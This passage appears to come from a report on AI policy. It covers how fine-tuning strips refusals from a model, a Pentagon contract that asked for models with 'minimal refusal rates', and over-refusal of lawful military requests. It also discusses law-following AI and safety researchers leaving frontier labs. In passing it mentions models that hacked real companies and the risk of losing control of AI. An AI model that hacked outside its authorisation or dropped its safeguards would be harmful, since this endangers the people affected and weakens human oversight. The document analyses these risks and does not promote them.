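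Whoever controls a model can remove its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid most of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of further training. Developers have since added defences against such retraining by customers who use their systems over the internet, but these don't stop the developer or a government with its own copy. A law-following model therefore protects best against officials and executives who can use it but can't retrain it. Protection against those who can have it retrained depends on whether the engineers, or the AI that has replaced them, refuse to do it.

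### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon, however, has shown interest in models that rarely refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables included "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

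OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it wasn't the final version. A later agreement, signed on 27 February, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The Pentagon asked for such models, but OpenAI denies promising them, and the public can't tell what the two sides agreed to instead.

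Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also have a more innocent meaning, because consumer models refuse many things that soldiers do legally every day. The Intercept found, for example, that ChatGPT wouldn't help prioritise targets for airstrikes.

A refusal rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. For example, if military staff made 10,000 requests, 50 of them illegal, and a model declined 45 of the illegal ones and 455 harmless ones, its refusal rate would be 5%. Eliminating only the mistaken refusals would lower the rate to 0.45%, while removing every safeguard would lower it to zero. A contract that requires the lowest possible rate therefore rewards removing the safeguards, whereas separate targets for legal and illegal requests would reward eliminating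 the mistakes. The document that The Intercept obtained doesn't describe which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

Even if a model is well designed, it matters who chooses its limits. Khlaaf opposes unrestricted military AI, but she also worries that private companies are making wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations", including decisions about guardrails. Emil Michael, on the other side of the debate over military AI, made much the same complaint about Anthropic. A model's limits also apply to every military unit that uses it, so a developer's misjudgment would affect them all at once.

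Law-following AI partly meets this objection, because elected legislators write the rules and the developer only applies them. But applying them takes judgement. Two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the government had punished Anthropic illegally, and a model would have to settle harder questions in seconds. Military law has a workable compromise. Soldiers must generally presume that an order is lawful, but may not carry out one that is manifestly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Developers could train models to the same standard and have them refuse openly, so that a commander could give the task to a person or consult a lawyer. Such a model would rarely interfere with ordinary operations, but would seriously hinder anyone who needed its help arresting legislators.

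### Whether safety researchers should leave

All these safeguards need people who understand the systems and are willing to object. In September and October 2026, some of those people left the leading companies, and others argued about whether leaving was right. They mostly feared that developers would lose control of superhuman AI, rather than government misuse of it, but like an engineer on a targeting project, they had to choose whether to stay or leave.

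Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit in October and published an essay in the Atlantic that blamed the company's culture and said AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough" (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

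On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, asked others to follow them. He wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work at these companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned against motivated reasoning, having once told himself that the risks were remote so that he could carry on with work he loved. He rejected the argument that each company must win because the others would be worse, but conceded that those who stay have access to far more information and resources than anyone outside. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing, so he has an interest in persuading them to leave.

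Two senior people at Anthropic showed by example how staying can be useful. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are. Nolan points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that the agreement of current employees was new. Their statements made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

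Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, partly because company chiefs were also calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. The effect on AI development was smaller, and nobody has shown that a resignation delayed a model. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training, but Nolan connects this with the July letter and with incidents in which their models had hacked real companies, both of which came before Coxon left. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

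Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon did. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He also worries that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

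That last worry is a stronger reason to stay when the danger is a small group seizing power. A slower race would help even if no safety researchers remained inside the companies, but somebody has to be there to notice a hidden loyalty or an illegal order. If everyone with scruples followed Bengio's advice, plotters would have fewer people to hide from. But staying is only useful if those who stay would speak up. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had settled into fatalism and just tried to do their own part safely. An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them refuse, and telling a few colleagues, while the company still needs them.

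Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of companies' AI systems. He wants companies to be required to report safety incidents and submit to outside assessment, so that the public doesn't depend on employees being brave. An outside assessor can object without the company's permission and without risking a job there. But until the law requires such assessments, the companies decide how much outsiders may see.
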